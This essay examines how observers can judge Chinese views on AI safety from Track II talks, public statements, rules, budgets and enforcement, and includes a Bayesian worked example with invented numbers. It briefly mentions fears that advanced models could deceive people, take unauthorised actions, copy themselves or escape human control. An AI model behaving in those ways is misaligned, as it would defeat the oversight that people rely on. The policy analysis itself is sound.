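### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written just before the May 2026 summit, gives a more detailed account from a Chinese participant in other Track II exchanges. The author was struck by how differently the two sides understood "AI safety".

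Chinese policymakers and industry representatives mainly wanted to discuss existing problems, including American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules, humanlike chatbots and copyright in training data. The Americans focused on the most advanced models and asked whether these might learn to deceive people or take unauthorised actions. They argued that governments could not wait for a catastrophe before preparing.

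Some Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead the conversation when it had no federal AI law. The Americans answered that California had passed a law on advanced AI and that existing consumer protection and cybersecurity rules also applied. Some Americans proposed that both countries build a "killing switch" into their most advanced systems.

The author also describes Chinese objections to cooperation. Some experts worry that joint tests could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Others fear that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's support for the United Nations, or that Congress or a later administration would undo any agreement.

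This account is better evidence than Musk's, because it records disagreement and the reasons for it. Someone who only wanted to please American safety researchers would have claimed to share their fears. But opposing chip restrictions is also China's official position, so a Chinese speaker takes no risk by complaining about them.

By contrast, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse works on AI safety, so he probably spends much of his time with people who take the subject seriously, whereas Geopolitechs describes policymakers and industry. People can also accept that a danger is real and still rank it well below chips and copyright.

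In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) thinks Chinese companies believe AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself, partly because they have less computing power. He says policymakers seem to share this view. If he is right, the disagreement is largely about timing, and faster progress in China could narrow it.

### Why talk is weak evidence

Sheehan finds that the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power in the Chinese system, while those with power may have neither the experience nor the inclination to engage with foreigners. The CAC is an example of the second group, although it had many contacts with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter the Chinese market. A visitor is therefore more likely to hear from a Tsinghua professor than from the CAC officials who decide which chatbots may reach the public.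 Musk was an exception if he discussed AI with Ding, but no account identifies the official he discussed it with.

Speakers also adapt what they say to their audience. A minister who wants foreign investment has a reason to agree with an investor, as does a scholar with a host who might invite them again. The visitor's questions often show which answer they would like to hear.

Officials who give the same answer may be repeating one approved line. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of advanced AI. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering". On the same day as the China Daily and foreign ministry responses, China released its updated safety framework, which named the same self-improvement that worried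 Amodei. A visitor who asked ten officials about his proposal that week would probably have heard all ten dismiss it, and might have concluded that nobody in the government was concerned.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that such a conclusion would be wrong. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says Beijing takes the risks seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

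An interpreter also has to decide on the spot whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security", and the listener usually has no Chinese text to check later. Written texts can be hard to interpret too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the tests a Chinese chatbot must pass before release are "worlds away" from the standards Clark has in mind.

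Finally, listeners choose what to remember and report. When Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September 2026, a US official took this as a sign of growing concern in China about whether governments could contain the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). But Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". The official and Trump gave nearly opposite accounts of what China wanted, and Trump's account matched his own policy.

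Selective evidence can also make China look more threatening. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans anxious about losing a race overreact to selective evidence of Chinese strength. For example, they may mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

### What talk can reveal first

Conversations can still be useful despite these weaknesses, because documents appear late and usually leave out the arguments that preceded them. Sheehan learned from conversations that the NDRC had been given the job of coordinating AI policy and that agencies had competed for control of CnAISDA, neither of which the government has announced.

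A mid-level official is a better source on how the bureaucracy works, such as who drafted a text, than on what the top leaders feel. Someone who attended the meetings would know whether agencies had argued, and outsiders can compare the official's account with later evidence, such as the signatures on a rule. But few people know whether Xi is afraid of losing control of AI.

Conversations can also reveal how people use words. An American negotiator who had read the Geopolitechs account would know that the Chinese side might see "AI safety" on an agenda and prepare to discuss chips and content. The account also describes a fear that joint testing could become espionage, which does not appear in the one-sentence official reports on AI from New York and Shenzhen. Because governments can disown Track II talks, participants can try out an idea such as a shared shutdown mechanism years before any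 official would put it in writing.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a conversation should change an observer's mind. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent chance that the leaders would accept costly limits on AI, such as delaying a profitable model. If they would, an official voices concern about AI in 90 percent of conversations. If they would not, the official still does so in 70 percent, because expressing concern is polite and consistent with policy.

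Out of 1,000 imagined cases, the leaders would accept limits in 300, and the official expresses concern in 270 of those. In the other 700, the leaders would refuse, but the official still expresses concern in 490. The observer therefore hears concern in 760 cases, and the leaders would accept limits in 270 of them. Hearing concern in one conversation raises the estimated chance that the leaders would accept limits from 30 percent to only about 36 percent.

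Now suppose the observer sees the government give up something it values to limit AI, and that this happens in 40 percent of the cases where the leaders would accept such limits and 5 percent of the cases where they would not. That gives 120 cases where they would accept limits and 35 where they would not, so the estimate rises to 120 out of 155, or about 77 percent.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages:

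new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

| What the observer learns | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official voices concern | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 36% |
| An official voices no concern | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| The government takes a costly step | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| The government takes no costly step | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |

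With these numbers, an official who shows no concern changes the observer's estimate more than one who shows concern, because the observer expected to hear concern either way. This would not hold if the approved line that week were to dismiss American warnings.

Ten conversations can easily mislead an observer who counts speakers rather than independent sources. If ten officials had each formed their own view and spoken freely, the observer could multiply the odds by 1.3 (more exactly 9/7) ten times, and the estimate would reach 84 percent, higher than after a costly step. But if all ten are repeating a line that one office wrote, then once the observer has heard it from the first official, the other nine will say the same thing whether or not the leaders would accept limits. Their ratio is 1, and the estimate stays at 36 percent. If the ten had drawn on two independent sources, it would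 be 41 percent.

An observer can learn more from a conversation by asking which agency would stop a dangerous model and which test the model would have to fail. Almost any official can say that AI is risky, but fewer could answer these questions. If an official could answer them in 30 percent of conversations when the leaders would accept limits, and in 5 percent when they would not, a good answer would raise the estimated chance that the leaders would accept limits to 72 percent. The observer could also check the answer later.

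A government's sacrifices are also hard to interpret, because it can make them for reasons other than safety. Cancelling the sale of Manus and rationing Nvidia chips both involved sacrifices, but their apparent aim was to keep technology and chip demand in China, not to make AI safer. Officials can also give orders privately, so an observer who sees no sacrifice cannot be sure that there was none.

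### Collections of public statements

Published statements avoid some of the problems of private conversations because anyone can check the wording. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected such statements from both countries in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals match people's intentions. They gave priority to officials and to scholars at leading institutions that advise the government. Durgin translated any statement that had no English version.

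They found that experts in both countries worried about general AI, rapid self-improvement and systems that escape human control, but that Chinese texts differed in treating politically forbidden content as a security risk. They described the Chinese scholars who spoke of threats to human existence as an "influential minority".

Wasil and Durgin say that their search was not systematic. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks were. Such a search can show that a view exists in China and that respected people may express it, but not how common the view is, because it misses people who never mention existential risk.

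Their examples also show a gap between scientists and officials. Of their seven Chinese quotations on safety, four come from scientists and three from one TC260 document on generative AI. None comes from an individual Chinese political leader, whereas the American examples include several members of Congress. In the document, TC260 tells companies to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, such as a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself. Its rules on content are far more exact, and so a better guide to what an inspector would check. They require companies to suspend a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

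Other collections have similar limits. Logogram chose three scientists partly because they were among the most outspoken on safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays. It describes the summaries as urgent and credible, though they often avoided subjects such as Party control. This is good evidence that Western arguments reach Chinese readers, but not that the readers or the censors agree with them.

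A statement is more significant when it comes from an authoritative publisher. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Party journal Qiushi warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the Qiushi article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Readers also differ over its key term, which some translate as "intelligence explosion" but some Chinese readers understand as a looser "intelligence burst". Because the text is published, readers can at least debate what it means, which they could not do with a remark made at dinner.

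### Rules, budgets, enforcement and appointments

Actions are generally stronger evidence than words, but each kind can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | What the authorities are prepared to punish | Regulators start with what they can test, and some orders stay private |
| Budgets | What the state or donors will pay for | Low spending may reflect legal barriers rather than indifference |
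| Enforcement | Which rules agencies act on | A burst of penalties may reflect a short campaign |
| Appointments | Who has authority and access | Leaders also choose people for loyalty, rank or diplomatic reasons |

Readers can easily infer too much about officials' motives from rules and official plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The plan is good evidence that officials want procedures for an AI emergency. But it gives no probability or date for one, and planners may have grouped these events for administrative reasons.

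The lack of private money for AI safety in China is clearer evidence of how the Party treats independent groups than of what scientists or leaders think about AI. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work there has "basically no money". The author, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people who would have loved to work on safety full-time but could not make a career of it. China has 539 billionaires, by Forbes's count, so a few donors could pay for a sizeable field. The obstacle is partly legal, because charities must register with the state and work under the Party's leadership, which makes independent organisations hard to fund.

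Enforcement tests whether officials mean what they have written. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites a 2025 review of AI safety in China that describes enforcement as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". Regulators who work this way may punish many companies one month and few the next, even if the danger has not changed, so an observer needs to look at several years of cases. Whom the regulators punish also matters, because the government gives up much less by closing a small website than by delaying a leading company's new model.

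Appointments are public more often than budgets or private orders, but observers can easily read too much into them. For example, China reportedly sent a vice premier to the Paris summit, but that choice probably reflected the invitation more than any new concern about AI.

Evidence is most convincing when sources with different weaknesses agree. For example, private accounts describe the NDRC as having a coordinating role, and its signature on the chatbot rules supports them. No similar agreement between sources yet supports the claim that China's leaders would accept limits on AI that require sacrifices. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that after the September 2026 summit, neither government had agreed "to slow anything down".
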